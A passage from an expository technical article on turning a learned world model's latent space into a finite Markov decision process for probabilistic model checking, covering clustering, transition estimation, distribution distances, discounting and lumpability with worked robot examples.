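# Turning the Latent Space of a Learned World Model into a Finite Markov Decision Process

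## What is a finite model of a latent space, and what can a model checker do with it?

A world model is a neural network trained to predict how an environment responds to actions. A robot or a game-playing program can use one to try out actions on the network's predictions instead of in the real world. Most recent world models predict in a compressed internal space, where each latent state is a vector of real numbers. Probabilistic model checking, a technique from formal verification, computes the probability that a system ever enters some bad condition. Its standard algorithms need a finite list of states, but a space of real vectors has infinitely many. Researchers have therefore developed ways to compress such a space into a finite Markov decision process, compute failure probabilities there, and bound how much those probabilities can differ from the true ones for the process that the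 finite model replaced.

### World models and latent states

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) splits a latent-space world model into an encoder and a latent dynamics model. The encoder turns the agent's observations and actions so far into a latent state z. The dynamics model takes z and an action and returns a probability distribution over the next z. *Learning Abstract World Models with a Group-Structured Latent Space* (2025) describes a variant in which another learned function predicts the reward and each latent state is a list of d real numbers, with d much smaller than the size of the raw input. Feeding each predicted z back into the dynamics model turns it into a simulator for training or testing a controller.

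A latent state is the network's summary, and it need not match the true state of the environment. If a camera cannot see behind a door, no encoder of a single frame can recover what is there, though an encoder with memory may approximate a probability distribution over the possibilities. Some world models, such as the one in *Sampling-based Kinodynamic Planning with World Models* (2026), predict from several recent latent states. The state must then be the whole window of recent latent vectors and actions, because a single vector does not determine the prediction.

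A model can also predict its next latent state perfectly when its latent states carry no information. Zhu gives the example of an encoder that maps every history to the same constant. Merging states to get a smaller model carries the same risk, because a model with only one state always predicts the next state correctly.

### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical model of acting under uncertainty. It has a set of states, including one initial state, and a set of actions. For each state and action, a transition function gives the probability of every next state, and a reward function gives a number. Labels record facts about states, such as "unsafe" or "goal". The model-checking literature usually defines MDPs as finite, as *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) does. Reinforcement learning,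 where an agent learns by trial and error, often uses MDPs with continuous state spaces.

The transition function takes only the current state and action as input. This is the Markov property, which means that earlier states and actions don't help predict the next state once the current ones are known.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a memoryless policy depends only on the current state. Fixing a memoryless policy removes the choices from the MDP and leaves a Markov chain, in which every state has exactly one distribution over next states.

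For example, a model of a robot crossing a room to its charging dock might have three states: crossing, docked (label "goal") and collided (label "unsafe"). The robot never leaves the docked or collided state. While crossing, it can drive fast or slow. A fast step leaves it crossing with probability 0.7, docks it with probability 0.2 and ends in a collision with probability 0.1. For a slow step, the probabilities are 0.9, 0.06 and 0.04.

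### What a model checker computes

A probabilistic model checker takes such a model and a property written in a formal language, and returns yes, no or a number. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, trace the technique to work on randomised algorithms in the 1980s and list later uses on airbag systems, pacemakers and spacecraft designs. They name PRISM, Storm and the Modest toolset as the mature general-purpose tools.

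The basic property is reachability, the probability of ever entering a state with a given label. The probability of never colliding, a safety property, is one minus the probability of ever colliding. In PRISM's property language, which Storm also accepts, `Pmax=? [ F "unsafe" ]` is the query for the highest probability, over all policies, of eventually reaching an unsafe state. Replacing `Pmax` with `Pmin` gives the lowest.

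*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this on a children's board game. The players try to pick all the fruit from four trees before a raven, which advances when one face of a six-sided die comes up, reaches the orchard. The model has 22,469 states, and Storm computes that the best play wins with probability 0.6314. This probability accounts for every possible sequence of throws, and Storm computes it without simulating any games. Storm can also return the policy that achieves it.

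Let p be the probability that a crossing robot that always drives fast eventually collides. On the next step, it either collides, with probability 0.1, or is still crossing, with probability 0.7, and again has probability p of eventually colliding. So p = 0.1 + 0.7p, which gives p = 1/3. For slow driving, the equation is p = 0.04 + 0.9p, which gives p = 0.4. Slow driving has a higher overall collision probability despite its lower risk per step, because the robot spends ten steps on the floor on average instead of about three. The maximum over policies is therefore 0.4 and the minimum is 1/3.

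Larger models need an algorithm, and most tools default to value iteration. It first gives every unsafe state the value 1 and every other state 0. Each round replaces a state's value with the probability-weighted average of its successors' values, using whichever action makes that average largest (or smallest, for a minimum). For the crossing state, the maximum goes 0.1, 0.17, 0.219 and so on. Fast driving looks more dangerous for the first seven rounds. From the eighth round, slow driving gives the larger average, and the value climbs towards 0.4, closing a tenth of the remaining gap each round.

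Value iteration can stop too early and report a probability that is far from the true one. If a robot collides with probability one in ten million per step and docks with probability two in ten million, its chance of ever colliding is 1/3. But the first round of value iteration moves the estimate from 0 to only 0.0000001, so a program that stops when the estimate changes by less than a millionth would report a collision probability of practically zero. *The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms*, by Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, reports a test of value iteration with a naive stopping rule like this on a deliberately difficult model. Both tools tested returned a minimum probability of 0.247 and a maximum of 0.500, where the true values are 1/3 and 2/3. Sound variants of the algorithm bracket the true value to within a chosen error, and exact rational arithmetic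 avoids rounding altogether, but both can be slow. In this field, "exact" usually means accurate to a stated precision, and the user has to choose a method that guarantees that precision, which matters most when failures are rare and runs are long.

### Discounted reachability

Reinforcement learning usually gives less weight to later events, through a discount factor γ below 1, and much of the theory about learned finite models does the same. In *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023) define discounted reachability as the average of γ raised to the number of steps before the first visit to a labelled state, counting runs that never reach one as zero. This is also the probability of reaching such a state if every step carries a 1 − γ chance of ending the run.

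For the fast robot the equation becomes p = γ(0.1 + 0.7p). The table gives the results for both actions.

| Action | Plain probability of collision | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always fast | 0.333 | 0.322 | 0.243 |
| Always slow | 0.400 | 0.363 | 0.189 |

As γ approaches 1, the discounted value approaches the plain probability. But at γ = 0.9 the ranking is reversed, and slow driving looks safer because its collisions tend to come later. A discounted failure probability never exceeds the plain one, so anyone who reads it as the chance of an accident may underestimate the risk. For example, at γ = 0.99, a failure certain to happen in exactly 100 steps counts as only 0.37.

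Discounting is mathematically convenient because each round of value iteration then multiplies the error by at most γ, which makes it easy to set a reliable stopping rule. Without discounting, as Hartmanns and colleagues explain, this guarantee disappears and the stopping problem above returns.

### Why the latent space needs a finite replacement

The PRISM manual describes the tool's method as exhaustive search and numerical solution. Value iteration stores one number per state, which is impossible for a space of real vectors because it has uncountably many states. A computer's limited precision makes the number of vectors finite, but 32 coordinates of 32 bits each still allow 2^1024 of them. Even a crude grid with ten intervals per coordinate has 10^32 cells. By comparison, the Bluetooth models that Kwiatkowska and colleagues cite as a good example of large-scale verification had more than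 10^10 states, and their regular structure allowed a compact symbolic encoding. Transition probabilities estimated by sampling a neural network will rarely be so regular.

Model checkers often build the list of states by starting from the initial state and following every transition until they find no new states. This also fails here, because a stochastic dynamics model that draws the next vector from a continuous distribution will practically never produce the same vector twice, and the exploration does not end.

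The solution is to replace the space with a smaller, explicit MDP, called the latent MDP. Each of its states, called an abstract state, represents a region of original states. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2021) describes what must connect the two models.

An embedding function φ maps each original state to its abstract state. One can build φ by clustering latent vectors or by training a network whose codes are discrete from the start.

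The latent MDP also needs transition probabilities between abstract states. The simplest way to estimate them is to run the original model, map each state to an abstract state with φ, and count the transitions. If 100 of 1,000 fast steps from "crossing" lead to "collided", the estimated probability is 0.1.

Delgrange and colleagues assume that every original state has the same labels as its abstract state. Without this assumption, φ could put a robot one centimetre from the wall into the same abstract state as one that has hit it. Labelling that state "unsafe" would raise false alarms and labelling it "safe" would hide real collisions, so neither label would allow a correct answer to a query about collisions. The assumption also rules out the single-state model that predicts perfectly but doesn't distinguish between any states, because states with different labels must stay separate. It still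 allows φ to merge two safe states with very different futures.

Finally, the policy must take abstract states as input. Such a latent policy can run directly in the latent MDP, and it can run in the original model if φ first maps each state to an abstract state. A policy that takes the full latent vector as input could choose different actions in states that φ merges, and the latent MDP could not represent that behavior. If the original actions are continuous, a second map converts each abstract action into an original one.

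### Environment, world model and latent MDP

The literature does not use consistent names for the environment, the world model and the latent MDP. The environment is the real system, or a hand-written simulator of it. The world model is the neural network trained to imitate the environment. The latent MDP is the finite object that the model checker receives. Here φ means the map to abstract states, but Zhu uses φ for the world model's own encoder, whose output is typically still a continuous vector. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) uses "world model" for the latent MDP.

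In much of the published work, the original model (the process being abstracted) is an environment simulator. The methods do not need its equations, and Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, notes that being able to simulate the environment is sufficient. The counting procedure does not depend on what produces the samples, so the same constructions apply when a trained world model replaces the simulator.

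The result then applies to that world model. Suppose a latent MDP gives a collision probability of 0.02, and a bound shows that the world model's collision probability is within 0.01 of that. The probability of a collision in the world model is then at most 0.03. The real robot's collision probability may differ, because the world model may itself be wrong, and measuring that error requires data from the environment. At worst, the latent MDP's error relative to the world model and the world model's error relative to the environment add up. *Sampling-based Kinodynamic Planning with World Models* similarly notes that reaching the goal inside the learned model does not guarantee success on the true system.

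### Distances between distributions

Judging a latent MDP requires comparing its distribution over next states with the original model's distribution after φ has translated it. For the fast robot, the original model gives (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for crossing, docked and collided. Suppose the latent MDP gives (0.7, 0.25, 0.05).

Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions assign to any event. On a finite set, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences in their probabilities for each element, which here is (0 + 0.05 + 0.05)/2 = 0.05. It ranges from 0 to 1.

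Wasserstein distance is the least average distance over which probability must move to turn one distribution into the other, so it depends on how far apart the states are. Here 0.05 of the probability has to move between collided and docked. If those two states are at distance 1, the Wasserstein distance is 0.05. If their codes are only 0.1 apart, it is 0.005. When every pair of distinct states is at distance 1, Wasserstein and total variation distance are equal, a fact Delgrange and colleagues use for finite latent MDPs. In general the two can differ greatly. *Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence* (2011) gives an example that compares a distribution entirely at 0 with one that puts probability 1/n at the point n and the rest at 0. For n = 1,000, the total variation distance is 0.001, but the Wasserstein distance is 1.

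Kullback-Leibler divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. From the original to the latent distribution it is 0.2 ln(0.2/0.25) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05), or about 0.025, and in the other direction it is about 0.021. *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) points out that this asymmetry means it is not a distance in the strict sense. It also becomes infinite when the second distribution gives probability zero to an outcome that is possible under the first. If a latent MDP were built from data with no collisions and had probabilities (0.7, 0.3, 0) for the same step, the divergence from the original to the latent distribution would be infinite, while the total variation distance would be only 0.1.

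None of these numbers is the error in the collision probability. With 0.05 in place of 0.1, the chance of ever colliding drops from 1/3 to 0.05/0.3 = 1/6. A one-step discrepancy of 0.05 changes the collision probability by about 0.17 because the robot takes the flawed step repeatedly. Bounds on the value gap, the difference between a policy's value in the original model and in the latent MDP, must account for this accumulation.

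### The stationary distribution

A latent MDP will fit well in some states and badly in others, so measuring its quality with a single number requires weighting the states. The usual weights come from the stationary distribution, the long-run share of time that a policy spends in each state. Formally, a distribution is stationary if, when we draw a state from it and the policy takes one action, the next state has the same distribution.

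Suppose the fast robot returns to the start of the room after every docking and every collision. Each visit to "crossing" then leads on average to 0.2 visits to "docked" and 0.1 to "collided". Dividing by the total of 1.3 gives the long-run share of visits to each state, which is 0.77 for "crossing", 0.15 for "docked" and 0.08 for "collided". Without the restarts, these shares would not be unique, because a robot could stay docked forever or collided forever. Delgrange and colleagues therefore assume that the process is ergodic, meaning that under every policy it settles into the same long-run distribution wherever it starts. They note that learning in episodes, with a reset after each, satisfies this assumption.

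This averaging is practical because running the policy in a simulator produces states in roughly these proportions. However, errors in rarely visited states have little effect on the average. Delgrange and colleagues give an example in *Deep SPI* where the data-collecting policy almost never takes the action that leads into one region. The finite model assigns a reward of 20 to an abstract state there, although the true reward is negative, and the average losses barely change. A policy optimized in the finite model then goes straight to that region.

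## How does clustering turn latent vectors into abstract states?

The most direct way to build a latent MDP is to group the latent vectors that a trained world model produces, treat each group as an abstract state, and count how often the model moves from one group to another. This leaves the model unchanged. The same procedure works on any recurrent network, which carries an internal vector from one time step to the next. Most of the evidence comes from recurrent networks for speech recognition or game playing, or from the raw states of simulators, and less comes from world models.

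### Collecting and reducing the vectors

Clustering starts with a set of runs, each a sequence of latent vectors and actions. The vectors can be encoded from recorded observations, so that the transition counts describe the environment as the encoder represents it, or predicted by the world model, so that the counts describe the model itself. Pooling both kinds of run would produce a latent MDP that describes neither the environment nor the world model.

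A world model can generate runs from any stored vector and with any action, so it can sample the moment before a collision thousands of times, which would be impractical with a real robot. But its predictions there may be poor if its training data contained few such moments.

Latent vectors can have hundreds of coordinates, so many pipelines reduce them to a few before clustering. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions in which the vectors vary most and discards the rest. *DeepStellar* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2019) used PCA to shrink the memory vectors of speech-recognition networks from as many as 4,096 coordinates to two, three or six. However, PCA may discard important information that varies little. For example, it may drop a coordinate that changes only when the robot touches a wall if the robot rarely touches one.

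Tappler, Muškardin and colleagues (2023) use a different criterion in CASTLE, the method they present in *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics*. They apply linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which finds the axes that best separate states where an agent took different actions. They reason that reducing the number of dimensions loses little if the remaining coordinates still predict the agent's action. This makes sense for control, but the coordinates that predict an agent's actions may not be the ones that predict its failures.

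### Grouping the vectors

The usual clustering algorithm is k-means. It starts with k points called centroids, assigns every vector to the nearest one, and moves each centroid to the mean of its vectors. It repeats the assignment and the move until the assignments stop changing. The embedding function φ then maps any latent vector, including one absent from the data, to its nearest centroid.

There are several alternatives to k-means. *DeepSeer* (2023), a tool for explaining and debugging recurrent networks, fits a Gaussian mixture, which describes the data as overlapping bell-shaped clouds. These clouds can be long and thin, whereas k-means tends to produce compact clusters. Hierarchical clustering starts with each vector in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. The merges form a tree, which one can cut to get any number of clusters. But a straightforward version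 compares all pairs of vectors, about 5 billion for 100,000 vectors, and the method needs a separate rule for assigning new vectors to clusters. *DeepStellar* cuts each remaining axis into equal intervals instead of clustering, and treats each box in the resulting grid as an abstract state.

All of these methods depend on the distance measure. Latent coordinates have no natural units, and in straight-line distance a coordinate that ranges over 100 outweighs one that ranges over 1, even if the smaller one records whether a gripper is holding something. Tappler and colleagues suggest scaling the data to zero mean and unit variance before clustering. This gives all coordinates similar weight, which assumes that they matter about equally.

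### Attaching labels

K-means ignores labels, so a cluster can contain both safe and unsafe states. The simplest remedy is to define each abstract state as a pair of a label and a nearest centroid. A cluster containing both kinds of state then becomes two abstract states, and φ preserves labels, as Delgrange and colleagues require. CASTLE similarly attaches "goal" or "bad" to the cluster number when either applies, and treats each combination as a distinct observation.

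This works only if the label depends on the state alone. In Mountain Car, one of CASTLE's test tasks, an underpowered car has 200 steps to reach the top of a hill. If it runs out of time, the final state of the episode is labeled "bad". The same position and speed can therefore be labeled bad at step 200 but not at step 50. The label would depend on the state alone only if the state included the step count.

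Generated runs also have no simulator to report collisions, so they need a classifier trained to detect collisions from the latent vector. The classifier's mistakes affect the risk estimate. If it misses one collision in ten, the estimated risk per step falls by a tenth.

### From counts to probabilities

Let N(i, a) be the number of times the runs took action a in abstract state i, and N(i, a, j) the number of those steps that led to abstract state j. The estimated transition probability is N(i, a, j) / N(i, a). *DeepStellar* leaves the actions out of this ratio, which gives a Markov chain. Its forerunner, *DeepCruiser* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2018), keeps separate probabilities for each group of similar inputs to the network, which gives an MDP. In a world model, the action takes the place of the input.

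Suppose clustering divides the floor in the robot example into "open floor" and "near wall", with "docked" and "collided" as separate abstract states. The table shows invented counts, with the resulting probabilities in brackets.

| State and action | Steps | To open floor | To near wall | To docked | To collided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open floor, fast | 400 | 240 (0.60) | 100 (0.25) | 60 (0.15) | 0 (0) |
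| Open floor, slow | 200 | 150 (0.75) | 30 (0.15) | 20 (0.10) | 0 (0) |
| Near wall, fast | 100 | 50 (0.50) | 20 (0.20) | 10 (0.10) | 20 (0.20) |
| Near wall, slow | 5 | 3 (0.60) | 2 (0.40) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |

For a robot that starts on the open floor, the highest collision probability over all policies is 0.26, which it gets by always driving fast. The lowest is exactly zero, which it gets by driving slowly near the wall, and it still eventually docks. That estimate of zero is based on only five observations of driving slowly near the wall, none of which ended in a collision. If the true collision probability of that action were 0.45, five steps in a row would still pass without a collision about one time in twenty.

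As in the *Deep SPI* example, a search for the best policy tends to exploit such errors, while a search for the worst policy tends to select actions that look dangerous only by chance.

### How many samples a transition needs

The standard error of a probability p estimated from n independent steps is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the 0.20 in the table, estimated from 100 steps, the standard error is 0.04, and halving it takes four times as many steps. Guaranteeing a given accuracy takes more steps. Under Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent samples, it takes about 18,400 steps to put one estimate within 0.01 of the truth with 95% confidence. The relative error is larger for rare events. If an action causes a collision once in 1,000 steps on average, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 steps will contain none.

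These numbers apply to every pair of abstract state and action, so more clusters mean fewer samples for each pair. In Mountain Car, Tappler and colleagues began with about 300,000 steps, 256 clusters and three actions, or roughly 390 steps per pair on average. The actual counts vary widely between pairs because a competent agent rarely takes bad actions.

Some state-action pairs will have no data. One option is to remove the action from that state, but a query for the highest collision probability then leaves out whatever the action might have done. Another is to send the missing action to an extra state labeled "unsafe", which is cautious but may make the highest probability too large to be useful. Adding a small constant to every count avoids zeros, but with a constant of 1, the slow action near the wall gets a collision probability of 1/9 that comes entirely from the constant.

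Intervals better reflect what the data support. An interval MDP gives a range for each transition probability, and the model checker computes the result for the least favourable values in those ranges. In the example, if the collision probability for driving slowly near the wall can be anywhere from 0 to 0.45 and the other rows are exact, the lowest collision probability that any policy can guarantee rises from 0 to 0.24. The tool *DARSY* (2026) uses this idea. It learns a finite model with sets of possible transition distributions from simulator data, and returns a policy with a certified lower bound on the probability that the system meets its specification.

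Clustering at least guarantees that every abstract state contains some data, which learned codes do not. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Planning under Uncertainty in Unknown Models*, trained a small world model with 256 possible codes on images of the ten digits, and only about ten codes decoded to a clear digit. Transitions mostly stayed among codes that the model had explored, but the researchers warn that even a small probability of reaching an unexplored code could be fatal for model checking.

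### Exporting the model

The last step is to write the states, labels and each action's successors in a format that a model checker can read. Volk and colleagues show how to do this for Storm from Python, including for interval MDPs. Model checkers expect every state to have a successor, so a cluster needs special treatment if every run that reached it ended there. Adding a transition from the cluster to itself is convenient, but if the runs ended because of a time limit, the robot then stays safe there forever in the model.

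To run the resulting latent policy in the original model, a program looks up the action for the centroid nearest to the current latent vector.

### How well clustered models work

CASTLE is the most complete test of this pipeline among the studies here, although it clusters the states of environment simulators rather than the latent vectors of a world model. Tappler and colleagues took 2,500 runs of a pretrained agent on each of four standard control tasks and clustered the states with k-means. Their learning algorithm, IOALERGIA, arranges the sequences of clusters and actions in a tree, with counts on the branches. It then merges two nodes if a statistical test finds no difference between what follows them. Two visits to the same cluster can therefore become different abstract states if different things tended to follow them, and the final MDPs have more states than clusters.

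PRISM then computed the policy with the highest probability of reaching the goal. The team ran this policy in the environment, added the new runs to the data and learned the model again, for 15 or 25 rounds of 50 episodes each. The table gives averages over five repetitions.

| Task | Clusters | States in the MDP | Result in the environment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cartpole | 128 | 213 | Reward 195, the threshold for solving the task |
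| Mountain Car | 256 | 363 | Reward −136, against −110 for the pretrained agent |
| Acrobot, hand-made features | 256 | 472 | Reaches the target within 100 steps in 42% of runs |
| Acrobot, LDA | 256 | 482 | The same in 4% of runs |
| Lunar Lander, hand-made features | 512 | 1,122 | Lands in 81% of runs |
| Lunar Lander, LDA | 512 | 1,100 | Lands in 35% of runs |

A few hundred states were enough to produce working controllers. The choice of features mattered, because Lunar Lander's success rate fell by more than half when LDA replaced features chosen by people who knew the task, even though the number of clusters stayed the same. The evidence for failure probabilities is weaker, because the results table reports success rates in the environment without comparing them with the probabilities PRISM computed. A model can rank actions well enough to land a spacecraft and still be far off about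 the chance of a crash. Labels matter too, because a single "bad" label for timeouts and crashes would hide the fact that the Lunar Lander policies failed by hovering near the landing pad, not by crashing.

Tappler and colleagues found that using more clusters gave better policies in Mountain Car and Cartpole but required more computation. The elbow method, a common rule of thumb that looks for the point where extra clusters stop making the groups much tighter, suggested about 128 clusters, but larger numbers performed better.

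*DeepStellar* shows what happens when the grid is too fine. Du and colleagues slightly distorted speech recordings and measured how much the abstract states visited by the original and distorted versions overlapped. If the abstraction captures what the network is doing, overlap should correlate negatively with the difference between the two transcripts. For one speech network, the correlation was −0.34 with 107 abstract states, −0.54 with about 65,000 and −0.06 with 15.8 million. In the finest grid, even two nearly identical recordings share few cells. A very fine grid also makes the estimated transition probabilities unreliable. For an image classifier in the same study, the finest grid produced 194,765 states and only 213,978 distinct transitions, so most states had at most one recorded successor, to which the formula assigns a probability of 1. The resulting chain looks almost deterministic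 because each state has so little data.

### Discretizing the memory of a policy

Related work discretizes the memory of a recurrent policy instead of a model of the environment. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) collected memory vectors from policies trained to play Atari games and trained a small autoencoder on them. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, and this one allowed only the values −1, 0 and 1 in its compressed layer. Inserting it into the policy restricts the policy's memory to a finite set of codes. With 64 such units there are about 10^30 possible codes, but the Pong policy visited fewer than 400. Standard minimization, which merges states that always lead to the same actions, reduced these to three or four with no loss of score.

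Discretization lowered scores in two games, even after further training. The Breakout player's score fell from 773 to between 377 and 423, and the Space Invaders player's fell from 1,820 to between 1,040 and 1,430. Koul and colleagues attributed the lower scores to poor reconstruction in rare parts of the games. In Breakout, the player must press the fire button after clearing the first board, and the discretized version never did. Such rare moments add little to the average error that an autoencoder is trained to minimize, so it can reconstruct them badly. K-means can also represent them badly, because it minimizes average squared distance. This is a serious problem for safety analysis, because the states just before a failure are often rare too.

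The extracted machine describes only the policy, so calculating a collision probability also requires a model of the environment. Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020), in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, combine such a machine with a known finite model and check the combination in PRISM. In a navigation task with 160,000 states, a controller with nine memory states reached its target while avoiding obstacles with probability 0.98. On a grid with 625 states, the extracted controller had an expected cost of 35, compared with 531 for an earlier method with a hand-designed memory. When a controller fails the check, Carr and colleagues look at its choices in the critical states. If the choices are close to random, they train the network on more data. Otherwise, they allow more memory states.

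PRISM's result here is correct for the extracted controller in the given environment model, even if that controller imitates the original network poorly. There is no such guarantee when clustering a world model, because the transition probabilities are estimates that depend on the clusters.

### When nearby vectors have different futures

The main objection to the whole approach is that closeness in latent space need not mean similar future behavior. Many world models learn their latent space by reconstructing images, so two places that look alike get similar vectors. Suppose a cluster covers two identical-looking corridors, and the next step ends in a fall with probability 0.2 in one and 0 in the other. If the runs visit both equally often, counting gives 0.1 for each. More data only makes the 0.1 more precise, and a policy that prefers one corridor would change it. (The merged state also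 stops being Markov, since knowing how the robot got there would help to predict what happens next.)

Xia, Lu and colleagues (2025) observed this kind of mixing in *Cloning Deterministic Worlds*. They trained world models on first-person views of two mazes and a Minecraft map, grouped the latent vectors into 20 clusters with k-means, and plotted each frame at its true position. With a standard variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images, individual clusters contained frames from distant parts of the map. The world model built on this autoencoder also tended to jump between separate places with similar walls. A latent MDP built from these clusters would contain the same impossible jumps.

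The remedy is to train the latent space differently. The encoder takes several recent frames as input, one extra training term pulls together vectors from the same short stretch of a run, and another pushes apart vectors from different runs. With these changes, the clusters mostly matched single rooms or corridors. A small network trained to predict the agent's position and orientation from the latent vector also became more accurate, with its error falling from 0.082 to 0.031 in the small maze and from 0.137 to 0.081 in Minecraft.

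This answers the objection only in part. Xia and colleagues used clustering as a diagnostic and did not estimate transition probabilities from it, and all their environments were deterministic. States that are close in time can also have different futures. For example, the last state in which a robot can still brake in time is one step before the first in which it cannot, and a training term that pulls neighbouring moments together pushes both states towards the same cluster. Separating collided states by label does not help, because neither state is a collision yet.

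*Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* (2026) relies on a similar assumption about distance. It turns the latent vectors of a frozen world model into a graph by linking consecutive vectors from the same run and nearby vectors from any run. The distance threshold is based on how far the model typically moves in one step. A planner can recover from a wrong link by replanning as it goes, but a failure probability computed over wrong links has no such correction.

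Other methods use what happens next to form the groups. *STRIPS-WM* (2026) trains discrete codes so that each code predicts the next and the two together identify the action that connected them. CASTLE uses ordinary clusters and then splits them with IOALERGIA. But IOALERGIA can separate two situations only if different sequences of clusters and actions lead to them and there are enough runs for its test to detect different outcomes. If the robot reaches both corridors through the same sequence, they remain one abstract state.

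## When does a discretized latent space stop being Markov?

The abstract state that merged two identical-looking corridors was no longer Markov. A model checker cannot detect this because it receives one transition distribution for each abstract state and action, and applies it on every visit. The failure probability it computes can therefore be wrong even if the transition counts come from unlimited data.

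### The lumpability condition

A Markov chain is lumpable for a given partition if merging the states in each cell produces another Markov chain, whatever the starting distribution. John Kemeny and Laurie Snell proved a necessary and sufficient condition for this, which *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) restates. For every pair of cells i and j, all states x in i must have the same total probability P(j | x) of moving into j in one step, though their probabilities of reaching individual states in j may differ. That shared total is the merged chain's transition probability from i to j.

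Kemeny and Snell's example is the weather in the Land of Oz. A nice day is followed by rain or snow with probability 1/2 each. A rainy or snowy day is followed by the same weather with probability 1/2 and by each of the other two kinds with probability 1/4. Merging rain and snow into "bad weather" works because a nice day follows either of them with probability 1/4. Nice and rainy days can't be merged this way, since snow follows a nice day with probability 1/2 but a rainy day with probability 1/4.

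Some chains violate the condition but still give a Markov process from particular starting distributions. *Weak lumping of left-invariant random walks on left cosets of finite groups* (2024) studies this weaker property. The property is an unreliable basis for model checking because it may not hold from a different starting state.

In an MDP, the condition must hold for every action, and merged states must also have the same labels and rewards. This kind of merging is called bisimulation, which *Off-policy Evaluation with Deeply-abstracted States* (2024) describes as the type of abstraction that preserves the Markov property.

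A partition of a continuous latent space almost never meets the lumpability condition. Suppose that, for a given action, the dynamics model predicts the next latent vector as a Gaussian whose mean and spread vary continuously with the current vector. The probability of landing in cell j then also varies continuously. Lumpability requires this probability to be constant within each cell, so it could take only finitely many values across the whole space. A continuous function with finitely many values on a connected space must be constant. The next cell would therefore have the same distribution from every starting point, and knowing the current cell would not help predict it.

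This argument does not apply to deterministic dynamics, but for the discretized space to be Markov, all the states in a cell must then move into the same next cell. Usually some states cross a cell boundary while others do not. The transition loss, which appears in later bounds, measures how far the visited states are from meeting this condition.

### An example with two cells

Suppose a latent space has one coordinate, which starts at 0 and grows by 0.25 per step until it reaches the failure state F at 1. From F, the process either stays there or restarts at 0, each with probability 1/2. Cell A covers values from 0 up to but not including 0.5, and cell B covers values from 0.5 up to but not including 1. The process visits 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, then always fails at step 4.

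Each pass through A has one step that stays in A (from 0 to 0.25) and one that leaves it (from 0.25 to 0.5). Counting these steps gives A a 1/2 chance of staying and a 1/2 chance of moving to B. Similarly, B has a 1/2 chance of staying and a 1/2 chance of failing. In the finite model, the quickest route from A to failure takes two steps, through B, and has probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Two routes take exactly three steps, each with probability 1/8, and three routes take exactly four, each with probability 1/16.

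| Quantity | Original process | Finite model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of failure by step 2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Probability of failure by step 3 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Probability of failure by step 4 | 1 | 11/16 |
| Probability of ever failing | 1 | 1 |
| Mean number of steps to failure | 4 | 4 |
| Standard deviation of that number | 0 | 2 |
| Discounted reachability, γ = 0.9 | 0.656 | 0.669 |
| Long-run share of time in F | 1/3 | 1/3 |

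The finite model gives a false alarm for failure within three steps and misses almost a third of the risk of failure within four. The discounted value is 0.9⁴ = 0.656 for the original process and (0.45/0.55)² = 0.669 for the finite model. The finite model's value is higher because its spurious early failures raise the discounted value more than its late ones lower it. The difference is small at γ = 0.9 but larger at γ = 0.5, where the values are 0.063 for the original process and 0.111 for the finite model.

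The 1/2 is the correct average, but the finite model omits the position inside the cell. A process that enters A always stays for one more step and then leaves.

### Which answers survive

Some rows of the table agree exactly, and this is not a coincidence. Consider runs that start from a fixed distribution, follow a fixed policy and always reach some final state, such as "docked" or "collided", with a cell of its own. Let n_i be the average number of visits to cell i per run, and T_ij the fraction of those visits that lead to cell j. An average run then contains n_i T_ij moves from i to j. Every visit to j is either the start of a run or an arrival from another step, so

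n_j = s_j + Σ_i n_i T_ij,

where s_j is the probability of starting in j and the sum covers the non-final cells. The finite model's own visit numbers obey the same equations, which have only one solution when every run ends. The original process and the finite model must therefore agree on the average number of visits to each cell. They must also agree on the average length of a run and on the probability Σ_i n_i T_iF that it ends in failure, however crude the partition is.

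This argument is of limited use, because anyone with those complete runs could get the same failure probability by calculating the fraction that failed. People build finite models to answer other questions, such as what happens under a different policy, from a different starting state or within ten steps, and the argument doesn't apply to those questions.

The finite model preserves discounted reachability if the transition counts use the same discount. Weighting each transition at time t by γᵗ, and stopping at the first failure, treats discounting as a chance that the run ends at each step. In the two-cell example with γ = 0.9, the two visits to A get weights 1 and 0.9, so the chance of staying rises from 0.5 to 1/1.9 = 0.526. The same happens in B, and the finite model then gives the correct value, 0.656. But the transition probabilities have to be estimated separately for each discount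 factor.

Chemists have long faced this problem when they cluster the shapes of a simulated molecule and count the transitions between clusters over a fixed interval, called the lag time. The resulting Markov chain, a Markov state model, is like a latent MDP without actions. Aristoff, Webber and Zuckerman (2026) show in *Markov state models revisited* that even the mean time to reach a target is wrong if the counts come from the wrong kind of run. In their example, a walker on a row of eight positions steps left, steps right or stays, with probability 1/3 each, and cannot leave the row. They merge the positions into four pairs and ask how long the walker takes to get from the first pair to the last.

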